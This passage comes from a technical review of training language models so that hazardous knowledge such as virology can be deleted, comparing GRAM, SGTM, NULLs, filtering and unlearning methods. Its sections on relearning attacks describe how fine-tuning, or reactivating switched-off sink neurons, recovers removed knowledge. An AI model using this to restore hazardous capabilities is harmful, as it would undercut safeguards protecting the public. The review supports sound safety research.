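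The two measures are only roughly interchangeable because GRAM's curve follows one model through training, while SGTM's connects finished models of different sizes. A large model partway through training may not have the same loss as a small finished model that used the same compute, so a 95% penalty corresponds only roughly to a ratio of 0.05.

### Comparison with data filtering

In their children's-story experiment, Roland and colleagues tested 26-million-parameter models in five configurations. One kept only general stories, and each of the others also kept one of the four reserved topics. The table gives average compute ratios before any fine-tuning on the deleted topics.

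| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Deleted topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

GRAM's deleted topics ended up at about the level of the filtered models, and the difference of 0.01 is within the run-to-run uncertainty.

The LoRA baseline shows why the other columns matter. It trains a model on general stories, freezes it, and then trains a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each reserved topic. The frozen model never saw the reserved topics, so deleting an adapter leaves nothing learned from that topic. The baseline scored lower on deleted topics than the filtered models did, but it was also worse at general stories because part of its compute budget went to training the adapters. A model that predicts general stories badly will probably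 predict alien stories badly too.

Adding more modules didn't eliminate the separation. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of reserved topics from 4 to 20, with a fixed amount of text shared among them, the ratio on general stories stayed near 0.88. The ratio on deleted topics ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74 and rose somewhat with the number of topics.

Their 800-million-parameter models are a more realistic test. The models were trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four sensitive domains. The general data included papers on other subjects whose text was processed the same way as the sensitive papers. Otherwise a model trained only on general data might have done badly on virology papers just because it had never seen a paper's layout.

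GRAM roughly matched filtering on general, kept and deleted domains, using the compute of one training run instead of the five that filtering needed. GRAM's shared weights therefore predicted the deleted domains at most slightly better than a filtered model did. This result alone doesn't establish that GRAM removed anything, because MaxEnt also had a low ratio on deleted domains at this stage.

Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the amount of data in proportion. They compared GRAM with filtering in the configuration that keeps only general knowledge and virology. Filtering's compute ratio on the deleted domains fell as the models grew, and GRAM's stayed close to it at every size. They suspect that small models learn mostly general language from specialist text, and can learn the same thing from other text. They think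 larger models learn more domain-specific knowledge, which a filtered model can't get elsewhere.

In absolute terms, though, the bigger models still predict the deleted material better, as Roland and colleagues note. The evidence is also thinner for the two largest sizes, which had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's ratio on virology, the domain it was meant to keep, jumped above the trend. The most likely cause is a change in training. The method of accumulating gradients in the smaller models diluted the modules' updates, so Roland and colleagues trained those models on extra sensitive text to compensate. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra text. This probably didn't distort the results on deleted domains, since the same fix barely changed those results in a test at 200 million parameters.

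The closest equivalent in SGTM is its Wikipedia experiment with 254-million-parameter models. One filter drops the biology articles, and a stricter one also drops medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. Each method had the same compute budget, and the table gives the penalties after deletion.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
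| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative penalties arise because the filters replace the dropped articles with more text on other topics. SGTM uses compute on biology and then deletes the result. Shilov and colleagues report its penalty on other topics as 5% in the main results and the appendix's comparison, but as 6% in the introduction and at the end of the same appendix.

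SGTM lost more biology than either filter, but it also lost much more neighbouring knowledge than the biology filter. Shilov and colleagues interpret this favourably, since SGTM kept more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter but less biology than the biology filter. This could happen if the module absorbed the biology scattered through medical articles. The module could also have absorbed some medicine, which would explain the 38%.

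The gap between 95% and 99% is hard to interpret. The smallest of the four models used to fit the curve took about 1.8% as much compute as the largest, so a 99% penalty is outside the measured range. Shilov and colleagues also compared the methods throughout training by recording both losses at regular checkpoints. SGTM had the highest biology loss at any given loss on other topics, which is better evidence than the final penalty. They saw the same pattern when they removed articles on military topics instead of biology.

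All of these models are too small to give meaningful results on tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP, so loss has to serve as a proxy for capability. A change in loss may not correspond to a similar change in capability.

### When many forget documents have no label

Filtering depends on accurate labels, so researchers have tested how the methods compare when many labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues did this first, with the tree stories. They varied the share of forget stories that had a label and treated the unlabelled ones as retain stories. For each method, they trained at least five models per setting and measured how much the forget loss rose on correctly labelled stories.

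With complete labels, RMU raised the forget loss most, even above filtering. The filtered model had never trained on a tree story, so RMU's extra loss must reflect suppression or damage rather than less knowledge of trees. Whenever some labels were missing, Expand-Route-Ablate raised the loss more than every other method, and DEMix did worst.

Expand-Route-Ablate did worse on retain stories, and its performance on them fell further as it routed more text. To check whether its higher forget loss came only from cutting out neurons, Cloud and colleagues trained a control model that went through the same expansion, deletion and repair without any routing. Deletion had almost no effect on the control, so the routing was responsible. Some of the higher forget loss could still come from the damaged grammar seen in the model's samples.

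Shilov and colleagues ran a stricter version with 64-million-parameter models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They varied the percentage of Spanish stories left unlabelled and compared calibrated losses. The filtered model's Spanish loss dropped quickly with even a few unlabelled Spanish stories, while SGTM's dropped more slowly. SGTM also beat the 2024 method on both Spanish and English at every percentage they tried.

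When 1% of the Spanish stories had no label, SGTM finished with almost the same Spanish loss as a model trained with a perfect filter. Its English loss was slightly worse than that of a model whose filter missed the 1%, and about the same as that model's after 80% of its training. At equal English loss, SGTM still had the higher Spanish loss of the two, so general weakness doesn't explain the difference.

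Real classifiers also flag some harmless text. A filter discards that text, while SGTM uses it to train only the module. Shilov and colleagues simulated classifiers that missed Spanish stories and flagged harmless text at many different rates. Filtering matched SGTM's Spanish loss only when the classifier caught every Spanish story. SGTM's advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of them. SGTM hurt English performance most when the classifier was nearly perfect, which is also when a developer has the least reason to use SGTM.

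Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on realistic data with 400-million-parameter models, and removed the labels from half of the training data. The filtering and LoRA baselines treated the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM trained the shared weights and every module on it. To make this work, the researchers had to shrink each module to 1.25% of the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer, compared with 10% in their other experiments.

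With every module deleted, GRAM scored 0.60 on the sensitive domains, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99. The gap on the sensitive domains is much larger than the run-to-run variation, and the small loss on general text is unlikely to explain it. This is the strongest evidence that a module can outperform filtering, and absorption is the most likely explanation.

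However, the missing labels in this test were a random half of the data, so the module had learned from labelled papers similar to nearly every kind of unlabelled virology paper. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as papers with unusual terminology or hazardous passages inside harmless documents. If the module has never trained on anything similar, it may absorb much less. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question.

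A missing label is also a milder problem than a wrong one. GRAM could run all its modules on the unlabelled half because that half was marked as unlabelled. The virology module is usually off for a virology paper mislabelled as general text, so the 0.60 applies only to developers who can identify which documents they are unsure about.

### Measuring the leak

The forget loss shows how well the model predicts the forget set, but not what share of the unlabelled data leaked. Shilov and colleagues define leakage to answer that. They first train a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and record each model's Spanish loss. They then take an SGTM model's Spanish loss after deletion and find how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach it, interpolating between the two nearest models. Formally,

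$$\text{Leakage} = \frac{\left|D^{\text{forget}}_{\text{standard}}\right|}{\left|D^{\text{forget}}_{\text{unlabelled}}\right|} \quad \text{where} \quad \ell_{\text{forget}}(\theta_{\text{SGTM}}) = \ell_{\text{forget}}(\theta_{\text{standard}})$$

The numerator is the amount of forget data in the ordinary training run, and the denominator is the amount of unlabelled forget data in the SGTM run. Both runs use the same retain data.

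For example, when 20% of the Spanish stories had no label, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0067$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a model trained on filtered data learns normally from everything the filter misses. With a fifth of the labels missing, the SGTM model performed about as well on Spanish as a model whose filter had missed only 0.13% of the Spanish text.

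For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish stories were unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, and found it was lower in larger models at every labelling rate. They take this as a sign that the method will work better at larger scales.

The ratio could understate the leak. Shilov and colleagues used uncalibrated losses here to keep the comparison between model sizes simple. If deletion made some Spanish words artificially improbable, the SGTM model would appear to know less Spanish than it did, and its measured leakage would be too low. A ratio of token counts can also make a leak seem small when models learn the most from the first tokens. An ordinary model probably learns the most common Spanish words and word endings within its first million tokens.

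The ratio's denominator counts only unlabelled data. The SGTM model also trained on about 574 million labelled Spanish tokens, which could update the embeddings it kept after deletion. Any knowledge these tokens left behind would raise the numerator, and the ratio would include it as leakage from the unlabelled text. With perfect labels, the denominator is zero, so the ratio can't measure leaks from labelled text.

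The trend with size also has more than one possible cause. Every model's module had one attention head and 64 neurons per layer. Those neurons were one in eight of the feed-forward neurons in the smallest model and one in 32 in the largest. The largest model also trained for about eight times as many steps, so at the same labelling rate it trained on about eight times as much unlabelled Spanish. Its leakage would therefore have to be one-eighth of the smallest model's for the total leak to be the same.

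The total amount leaked may be what matters. Shilov and colleagues cite a data-poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, which found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. They use this to argue against filtering, because a larger model would need a more accurate filter. By the same reasoning, a falling leakage ratio is reassuring only if the total amount leaked isn't growing.

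Spanish and English stories are also unusually easy to separate, because a Spanish sentence differs from an English one at nearly every word. Virology and general biology share most of their vocabulary and much of their reasoning, so a leakage of 0.0067 between languages is weak evidence of how well SGTM would separate those two fields.

### Keeping the module useful

Strict isolation left SGTM's default Wikipedia model with a poorly trained biology module. The version with relaxed masking and a larger module learned biology much better. Before deletion, it was 3% worse than an ordinarily trained model on neighbouring topics and 1% better on others. For a company that wants to serve the model both with and without the module, this configuration is probably better, even though deletion removes less of its biology knowledge.

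GRAM's $p_{as}$ setting involves a similar trade-off. On children's stories, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the compute ratios on kept and deleted topics by similar amounts, so the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.15. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowledge in the shared weights, which remains after the module is deleted. Roland and colleagues recommend setting $p_{as}$ between 0.3 and 0.5.

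The trade-off is sometimes weaker. In their 200-million-parameter test, Roland and colleagues kept gradients from general text out of the modules' updates. The ratio on kept domains rose from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio on deleted ones stayed at about 0.70. This was a single run, but it suggests that poor training, as well as strict isolation, can make a module weak.

In the 800-million-parameter model, turning on GRAM's virology module brought the ratio on virology text to about 0.98. When Roland and colleagues multiplied the module's output by values between 0 and 1, performance on virology rose steadily with the multiplier, while performance on general text stayed flat. Virology performance was equally good with all four modules on, even though GRAM had never trained that way. LoRA adapters generally interfered with one another when more than one was active.

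## Relearning by fine-tuning after a module is deleted

Right after deletion, GRAM and the post-hoc method MaxEnt both leave a model with a high loss on the deleted domains. GRAM kept most of the domain knowledge out of the shared weights, while MaxEnt edited a model that already had it. Fine-tuning can reveal this difference, which the initial loss doesn't show. If the shared weights still hold the facts, fine-tuning on a small amount of text from the domain should lower the loss much faster than it does in a data-filtered model.

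### The choices in a relearning test

A tester fine-tunes the model on some text from the deleted domain and then measures the loss on different text from the same domain. Part of any improvement has little to do with facts, because a model fine-tuned on a handful of virology papers learns to expect citations and section headings and to give "virus" a higher probability everywhere. A data-filtered model learns this too, which is another reason to use it as the reference. The test also needs a model that went through post-hoc unlearning. If fine-tuning can't bring back knowledge in that model, it is probably too weak to find any in the others.

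Testers choose the amount of text and the amount of training separately. Two hundred passes over half a million tokens take as much compute as one pass over 100 million tokens, but the smaller sample contains far fewer facts. Some testers also mix in general text, which keeps the model's other abilities from degrading during the attack. An attacker who wants a usable model would probably do the same.

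The tester must also decide which weights can change. Someone with a downloaded copy can change all of them, but a module whose weights are all zero stays at zero under ordinary fine-tuning. In the two-neuron layer from the earlier example, the gradient for the module's down-projection $b_m$ has the activation $h_m$ as a factor, and the gradient for its up-projection $a_m$ has $b_m$ as a factor. After deletion, $a_m$ and $b_m$ are both zero, so $h_m$ is zero and both gradients are zero at every step. All the relearning therefore happens in the shared weights. An attacker could reset the module to small random values, but this would restore only its capacity to store knowledge, not the deleted knowledge.

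Relearning can be measured in two ways. One is to fix the sample of text, train until the loss on held-out text stops falling, and report the lowest loss. This assumes the attacker stops at the best moment, so a model that overfits quickly doesn't look resistant. But it doesn't show whether a larger sample would lower the loss further. The other is to fix a target loss, usually that of a baseline model trained on all the data, and count the tokens needed to reach it.

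The number of tokens needed to return to the original loss doesn't show how quickly most of the increase is undone. Suppose deletion raises the loss from 2.0 to 3.0 in two models. During fine-tuning, the first model's loss falls to 2.1 after 20 steps and takes another 330 steps to reach 2.0. The second model's loss falls steadily and also reaches 2.0 at step 350. Both models get the same score, although an attacker could undo 90% of the increase in the first model's loss in 20 steps.

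The experiments on models trained for removability differ on almost all of these choices.

| Experiment | Fine-tuning text | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Expand-Route-Ablate, tree stories | 64 forget stories | Lowest forget loss |
| Expand-Route-Ablate, virology | Two documents, for 20 steps | Lowest forget loss |
| SGTM, Wikipedia biology | Half biology and half other text, 260,000 biology tokens a step | Steps to reach the baseline's loss |
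| GRAM, children's stories | 128 sequences per topic, for 75 steps | Compute ratio afterwards |
| GRAM, realistic domains | 512 sequences per domain, for up to 200 passes | Compute ratio at the lowest loss |
| NULLs, Harry Potter | Part of the books | Loss at each step |

### Small samples against Expand-Route-Ablate

Cloud and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in 2024, on their 28-million-parameter story models. They measured each model's forget loss, applied the unlearning method, and fine-tuned the model on 64 forget stories. They then recorded how far the lowest loss during fine-tuning remained above the original value. A large gap suggests that the stories didn't help the model much. They repeated the test with different shares of the forget stories labelled.

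When some labels were missing, Expand-Route-Ablate kept a larger gap than data filtering, RMU and DEMix did. This matters for absorption because it shows that the advantage over filtering wasn't just an effect of deletion that fine-tuning on 64 stories could undo. However, the missing labels were again a random share of the stories, which is the easier case for absorption.

Expand-Route-Ablate did less well by comparison when the labels were complete. Filtering resisted relearning best, as expected, since the filtered model had never seen a tree story. Fine-tuning undid most of RMU's effect. Expand-Route-Ablate ended with a higher forget loss than RMU, but it also produced a weaker model in general. Once Cloud and colleagues corrected for this weakness, it resisted relearning only as well as RMU did.

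With perfect labels, the first deletion method did no better than the post-hoc method it was supposed to improve on. The unmasked down-projections may be part of the reason. Deleting the module and then applying RMU, as REX later did, gave better resistance than either method alone.

The larger test used the 0.7-billion-parameter model, in which Cloud and colleagues had routed 20 virology-related tokens. After deleting the module, they repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on educational web pages. They then trained it for 20 steps on two documents from the biology forget set that accompanies WMDP, and recorded the lowest loss on other documents from that set.

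| Validation text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and relearning | Remaining rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology forget set | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 | 0.182 |
| The same, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 | 0.171 |
| Educational web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 | 0.032 |

A rise of 0.182 means the typical probability the model gives to the right next token is 17% lower than before deletion. On the web pages it is 3% lower. Cloud and colleagues conclude that they localised and robustly removed virology capabilities. The difference between the two rises does show that the loss of ability was concentrated in biology, and the second row shows that it extended beyond the routed tokens.

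This result is weaker evidence of removal because two documents and 20 steps make a very small attack, and an attacker with the weights could easily use more of both. The main results also include no figure for a data-filtered model or an RMU model of this size. The 0.182 would mean that most of the knowledge had survived if a model that had never learned any virology kept a rise of 0.5 after the same attack, but that the deletion was nearly complete if such a model kept a rise of 0.2.

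The repair step further complicates the result. It trains on educational web pages, which include biology and contain the 20 routed tokens, so its 32 steps may have restored some biology knowledge before fine-tuning on the two documents began. Cloud and colleagues report the loss only after both stages, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### How much biology SGTM needs to recover

Shilov and colleagues ran a much larger attack on their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models. They updated all the weights on batches that were half biology and half other text, and counted the steps until the biology loss fell to that of the baseline trained on the whole corpus. They compared the results with those of the two filtered models and the baseline after RMU. For scale, biology made up about 137 million (3.7%) of the 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text.

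| Model | Steps to reach baseline | Biology tokens used | Share of the biology in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 10% |
| Biology filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

SGTM needed seven times as much biology text as RMU. The filtered models, which had seen no article labelled as biology, needed about two thirds as much biology text as the original corpus contained to catch up with a model that had trained on all of it. They probably needed less than the full amount because they were already competent in English and in neighbouring subjects. The filtered models appear to have been learning the subject, and SGTM took just as long as they did.

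Reversing RMU took 13 million tokens of fine-tuning, a tenth of the corpus's biology. That is far too little to learn the subject at the rate the filtered models did, so most of the biology must still have been in the weights. RMU had changed only the feed-forward weights of three of the model's 16 layers, in 250 steps with four sequences per batch, which left the other 13 layers unchanged from pretraining. Shilov and colleagues report only one RMU configuration, and a more aggressive one might have lasted longer. The experiments on ordinary pretrained models give broader evidence about post-hoc methods.

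The difference between 325 and 350 steps deserves less weight. All of the reported counts are multiples of 25, so Shilov and colleagues presumably measured the loss every 25 steps. If so, SGTM's lead over the biology filter is a single interval, and SGTM and the strict filter could differ by almost 25 steps and still have the same reported count.

SGTM may also have resisted relearning because it was a weaker model overall. It ended training with a higher loss on other topics than the filtered models. To check this explanation, Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had about the same loss on general knowledge as SGTM. These came from step 8,500 for the biology filter and step 8,000 for the strict filter, out of 9,689 steps in a full run.

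SGTM reached the baseline in roughly the same number of steps as the undertrained biology filter, and it kept a higher biology loss than the undertrained strict filter for about the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore doesn't explain SGTM's resistance to relearning, although its small lead over the biology filter in the main test disappeared in this comparison.

In the same experiment, SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the biology filter's at the start of fine-tuning, and then the two curves merged. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that deletion removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially, so the model could easily recover it. They add that the loss stayed high well into fine-tuning, which suggests that deletion removed a substantial part of the knowledge more thoroughly.

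Right after deletion, SGTM had a compute penalty of 99% on biology, compared with 95% for the biology filter. SGTM's curve began above the filter's but soon joined it, so a fairly short period of fine-tuning removed most of the extra forgetting. After that, SGTM was about as resistant to relearning as filtering.

One possible reason for the early drop is the unlabelled group, which held 90% of the non-biology articles. The module was running whenever the model trained on this group, so the shared weights may have learned some biology in a form that worked only together with the module. Deleting the module would make that knowledge unusable, but a small adjustment to the shared weights would restore it. No experiment has tested this. Fine-tuning SGTM models trained with unlabelled groups of different sizes would show whether the early drop is smaller when the group is smaller.

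The number of steps to baseline is a poor measure of a superficial part of this kind, as the example of the two hypothetical models that both scored 350 shows. How much of the lost ability had returned after 10 or 20 steps would be a better measure.

### A fixed sample against GRAM

Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same small sample and measured how much of the lost ability came back. On children's stories, they fine-tuned for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each deleted topic, at most 33,000 tokens per topic. They compared GRAM with filtering, LoRA adapters, MaxEnt and full branching. Full branching trains a model on general stories, makes one copy per reserved topic, and continues training all the weights of each copy on its own topic.

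The last column of the table gives the share of the missing compute ratio that fine-tuning restored. For GRAM, the ratio after deletion was 0.766, or 0.234 below the baseline. Fine-tuning raised it by 0.089, which is 38% of the shortfall.

| Method | Ratio on deleted topics | After fine-tuning | Shortfall restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.766 | 0.855 | 38% |
| Data filtering | 0.780 | 0.870 | 41% |
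| LoRA adapters | 0.692 | 0.774 | 27% |
| Full branching | 0.722 | 0.806 | 30% |
| MaxEnt | 0.840 | 0.983 | 89% |

Filtering, both kinds of branching and GRAM all gained between 0.08 and 0.09. In filtering and branching, the weights under attack had never trained on the deleted topics, so this gain is what a model without that training can learn from 128 sequences. GRAM gained about the same amount, even though 30% of the reserved stories had updated its shared weights. MaxEnt gained 0.143 and ended almost level with the baseline. Its margins of error are wide, at about 0.05, but the range still lies above GRAM's result.

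LoRA adapters and full branching ended with lower ratios than filtering, but this isn't evidence of better removal, because both were also worse at general stories. Full branching scored 0.87 there, only slightly higher than the adapters. DEMix barely recovered, going from 0.26 to 0.30, and is the clearest case of a model that relearns slowly because it learned poorly initially.

Relearning also depends on $p_{as}$, the fraction of reserved stories that update GRAM's shared weights. When Roland and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the ratio after fine-tuning rose from 0.78 to 0.97. At 1, the model recovered almost as fully as one treated with MaxEnt, so a developer who lets every forget document train the shared weights gets little lasting removal, at least on these stories. At the lower end, GRAM relearned less than the filtered models but was also weaker at general stories.

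The other settings mattered less. Raising $p_{cr}$, which sets how often general text is run with a random module, from 0 to 1 lowered the ratio after fine-tuning from 0.90 to 0.83, but it also reduced general ability at the top of the range. With 4 to 20 reserved topics, the ratio after fine-tuning ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, while the ratio on kept topics stayed near 0.90.

For the realistic domains, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the domain's own training data. They trained for up to 200 passes at a quarter of the peak pretraining learning rate and kept the lowest validation loss. In the 800-million-parameter models, GRAM and the LoRA adapters resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

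The LoRA result raises the question of whether gradient masking is worth using, since a developer could get the same resistance by training a filtered model and attaching adapters. Roland and colleagues think their setting favours adapters, because the sensitive domains were small and the model trained on them for only one pass. GRAM did better than adapters when half the labels were missing and when several modules were on together, but those tests did not measure relearning.

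### Relearning as models grow

Roland and colleagues repeated the attack on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using the same 512 sequences each time. In the smaller models, fine-tuning raised the ratio on deleted domains well above its value right after deletion. This gap narrowed for GRAM, the LoRA adapters and filtering as the models grew.

Roland and colleagues expected this, because the sample stayed the same size while the training data grew. The arithmetic shows how much the test changed:

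| Model size | Training tokens per domain | Sample as a share of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million | 22% |
| 800 million | 40 million | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 249 million | 0.2% |

For the smallest model, the attacker has more than a fifth of all the virology text that the baseline learned from, but for the largest, the share is 1/500. An attack that used the same share at every model size would be about a hundred times larger at 5 billion parameters than the one Roland and colleagues ran, and it might well recover much more.

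Fine-tuning on a fixed sample of half a million tokens closes less of the gap to the baseline as models grow. This is encouraging if the concern is someone who can't collect more data, but it doesn't show that larger models have less leaked knowledge in their shared weights. The comparison between GRAM and filtering is better evidence about leakage, because both were fine-tuned on the same sample. They stayed close to each other at every size, although the two largest sizes had only single runs, which could miss a small difference.

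### Why the SGTM and GRAM results are not comparable

SGTM's 92 million tokens is the amount of fine-tuning after which the model had fully recovered. GRAM's half million is the amount that Roland and colleagues chose to use, and they report how far the model had recovered by then. The two figures therefore don't show that SGTM withstood an attack 175 times larger.

The fine-tuning budgets also differ in how much distinct text they contain. GRAM's whole sample is as large as the biology text in two of SGTM's 350 steps, but over 200 passes the model could process about 105 million tokens of it, slightly more than SGTM's total. The attacks therefore use similar compute relative to model size, although GRAM's attacker trains on the same few hundred pieces of text repeatedly. Once the model has learned them, more passes teach it little about the rest of virology. But repetition is effective at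 restoring knowledge that is only hidden, since any text that uses the hidden facts can help expose them.

GRAM's small sample contains too little text to teach a subject, so a large recovery, like MaxEnt's, suggests that the knowledge was already there. SGTM's attack uses enough text to teach biology from scratch, and it measures how much fine-tuning a determined attacker would need. It is less sensitive to a small remnant of hidden knowledge, which would save the attacker only a few steps out of several hundred.

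Running both attacks on both systems would show how they compare. The small-sample attack is the more interesting one to run on SGTM because of its faster early drop. GRAM has not yet been tested against an attack that uses a large share of a domain's text.

### Removing a single source from NULLs

NULLs differs in what it removes, and this changes what a relearning test can show. Ghosal and colleagues divide the feed-forward neurons of each layer into a backbone, which runs on every document, and a pool of sink neurons. Their 1-billion-parameter Wikipedia model has 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sink neurons per layer. Each of the 6 million articles uses its own 100 sink neurons. A random number generator seeded with the article's title picks them, so anyone who knows the title can regenerate the selection. The forward pass sets the activations of all other sink neurons to zero.

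Each sink neuron belongs to 75,000 articles on average, because 6 million articles with 100 neurons each share a pool of 8,000. Only the combination of neurons is specific to an article. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the sinks still learn an article's peculiar facts first, because a backbone neuron receives conflicting updates from every article, while a sink neuron receives them from only one article in 80. Once the sinks predict a fact, the error that would train the backbone on it disappears. Whatever the backbone had already learned of the fact then fades under updates from other articles. This resembles the argument for absorption, but it has to hold for labelled text as well, since no mask stops an article from updating the backbone.

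To test removal, they turned factual sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the likelihood of the right answer with that of plausible wrong ones. Their truth ratio is

$$\mathrm{TR} = \frac{P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\tilde a \in A} P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $q$ is the question, $\hat a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, and $A$ is the set of wrong answers. The exponents turn the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If the right answer has two tokens and a probability of 0.04, its average is 0.2. If the wrong answers average 0.05, the truth ratio is 4. Ghosal and colleagues count a fact as known when the ratio is above 1.

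One experiment with NULLs removed an article by running the model with the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own, then compared the result with a model retrained without the article. The comparison covered facts shared by several articles, single-article facts that the retrained model could still predict, and single-article facts that it could not. NULLs matched the retrained model on all three. The truth ratio fell sharply for the facts that the retrained model could not predict and held steady for the other two.

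The retrained model scores badly on the first group by definition, because the group consists of the facts it fails on. The informative result is that NULLs also failed on those facts and kept the ones the retrained model kept. Two post-hoc methods were much worse at matching the retrained model. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the article badly, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains it to treat the article's text as a dispreferred answer. Both lowered the truth ratio on related articles about as fast as on the target.

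Ghosal and colleagues also looked for leakage into the backbone by changing the size of the sink pool in models trained on a quarter of Wikipedia. With a smaller pool, articles shared more of their sinks and the model learned fewer article-specific facts. The gap between the model without the article's sinks and the retrained model also widened slightly, which they read as slight leakage. Using more sink neurons per article helped the model memorise more, with the average truth ratio rising from about 1 with 50 neurons to 5.8 with 250, but it had no consistent effect on what remained after removal.

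### Relearning Harry Potter

The relearning test covers a larger source. Ghosal and colleagues trained another 1-billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning and treated the books as one more cluster with its own sinks. The reference model was the same size but trained on the web text alone.

With the Harry Potter sinks off, the NULLs model's loss on the books matched the reference model's. The models were then fine-tuned on part of the books, and their loss was tracked on a held-out part. The NULLs model's loss stayed close to the reference model's throughout. A standard transformer that had unlearned the books through NPO lost nearly all of the unlearning within 10 steps.

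This is good evidence that the backbone held little information specific to the books, since even a small amount should have given NULLs a head start over the reference. The evidence comes from one set of books with an unusual vocabulary, and Ghosal and colleagues don't say how much text they used for fine-tuning, so it is hard to compare with the other attacks. The web text probably also discusses Harry Potter, in which case both models had already learned something about him.

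The result is also weaker evidence about an open release than it seems. The test only switched off the Harry Potter sink neurons and left their weights in the model. An attacker with the files could restore the books without fine-tuning, by switching the right sinks back on. This doesn't undermine the result as a measure of leakage, but the developer would have to set the weights to zero before publishing the model. Ghosal and colleagues describe this option, although their tests switch the neurons off instead.

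When many sources share the pool, setting one source's sink neurons to zero also removes neurons that other sources use. In the Wikipedia model, deleting one article's sink neurons removes, on average, 1.25 of the 100 that any other article uses. One deletion is hardly noticeable, but after 55 an average article has lost half of its sink neurons, since $0.9875^{55} \approx 0.5$, and after 100 only 28% are left. A publisher that had to honour thousands of takedown requests in a model it had already released would run out of sinks long before it had honoured them all. A company that serves the model itself can avoid the problem by refusing to activate the sinks. GRAM and SGTM don't have the problem because their modules don't overlap.

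### What filtering itself withstands

In most of these tests, a model can at best relearn as slowly as one trained on filtered data, so the protection depends on how long a filtered model resists relearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a larger scale, with models of 6.9 billion parameters and a filter aimed at text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as models with existing post-training safeguards could resist.

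The filtered Wikipedia models of Shilov and colleagues recovered sooner, and did so completely after 85 to 92 million tokens. Those models are much smaller, and matching a small model's average loss on general biology is probably easier than becoming competent with specialised threat material. Neither result is a hard limit, because any competent model can learn a domain from enough text.

To relearn deleted knowledge, an attacker needs text that covers it and compute for fine-tuning. The text may be easy to get if the knowledge is in the open literature. The virology papers in GRAM's experiments come from Europe PMC, a public repository, and the 40 million tokens that the 800-million-parameter model trained on would be easy to collect. Compute is a more serious obstacle, and larger models need more of it because each fine-tuning step has to update more parameters.

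## Removal from models that are already trained

In the SGTM experiment, RMU failed because pretraining had put biology knowledge in the weights and RMU left most of it there. Developers who want to remove knowledge from a finished model always have this problem. They also rarely have a data-filtered model of the same size for comparison, so they can't easily tell whether fine-tuning taught the model something new or brought back something it already knew.

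### Testing facts that the fine-tuning text leaves out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that doesn't need a filtered model. They choose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them. They then fine-tune the model on most of the facts and test it on the rest. The fine-tuning facts don't reveal the others, so if the model does much better than guessing, the answers must have remained in its weights after unlearning.

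The test approximates a strict definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the answer only if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization began in 1948. If it had begun in 1949, a model trained on that world's text would have slightly different weights. After complete removal, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years the training text had given. Mutual information is impractical to calculate for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the untaught facts as an estimate. High accuracy shows that the information was there. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that it was gone, because a different attack might still find it.

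Most of their experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and four sets of facts:

- the years of major twentieth-century events
- questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, sorted into categories that share little information
- questions from WMDP, without those that overlap
- the birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger first taught the model by fine-tuning

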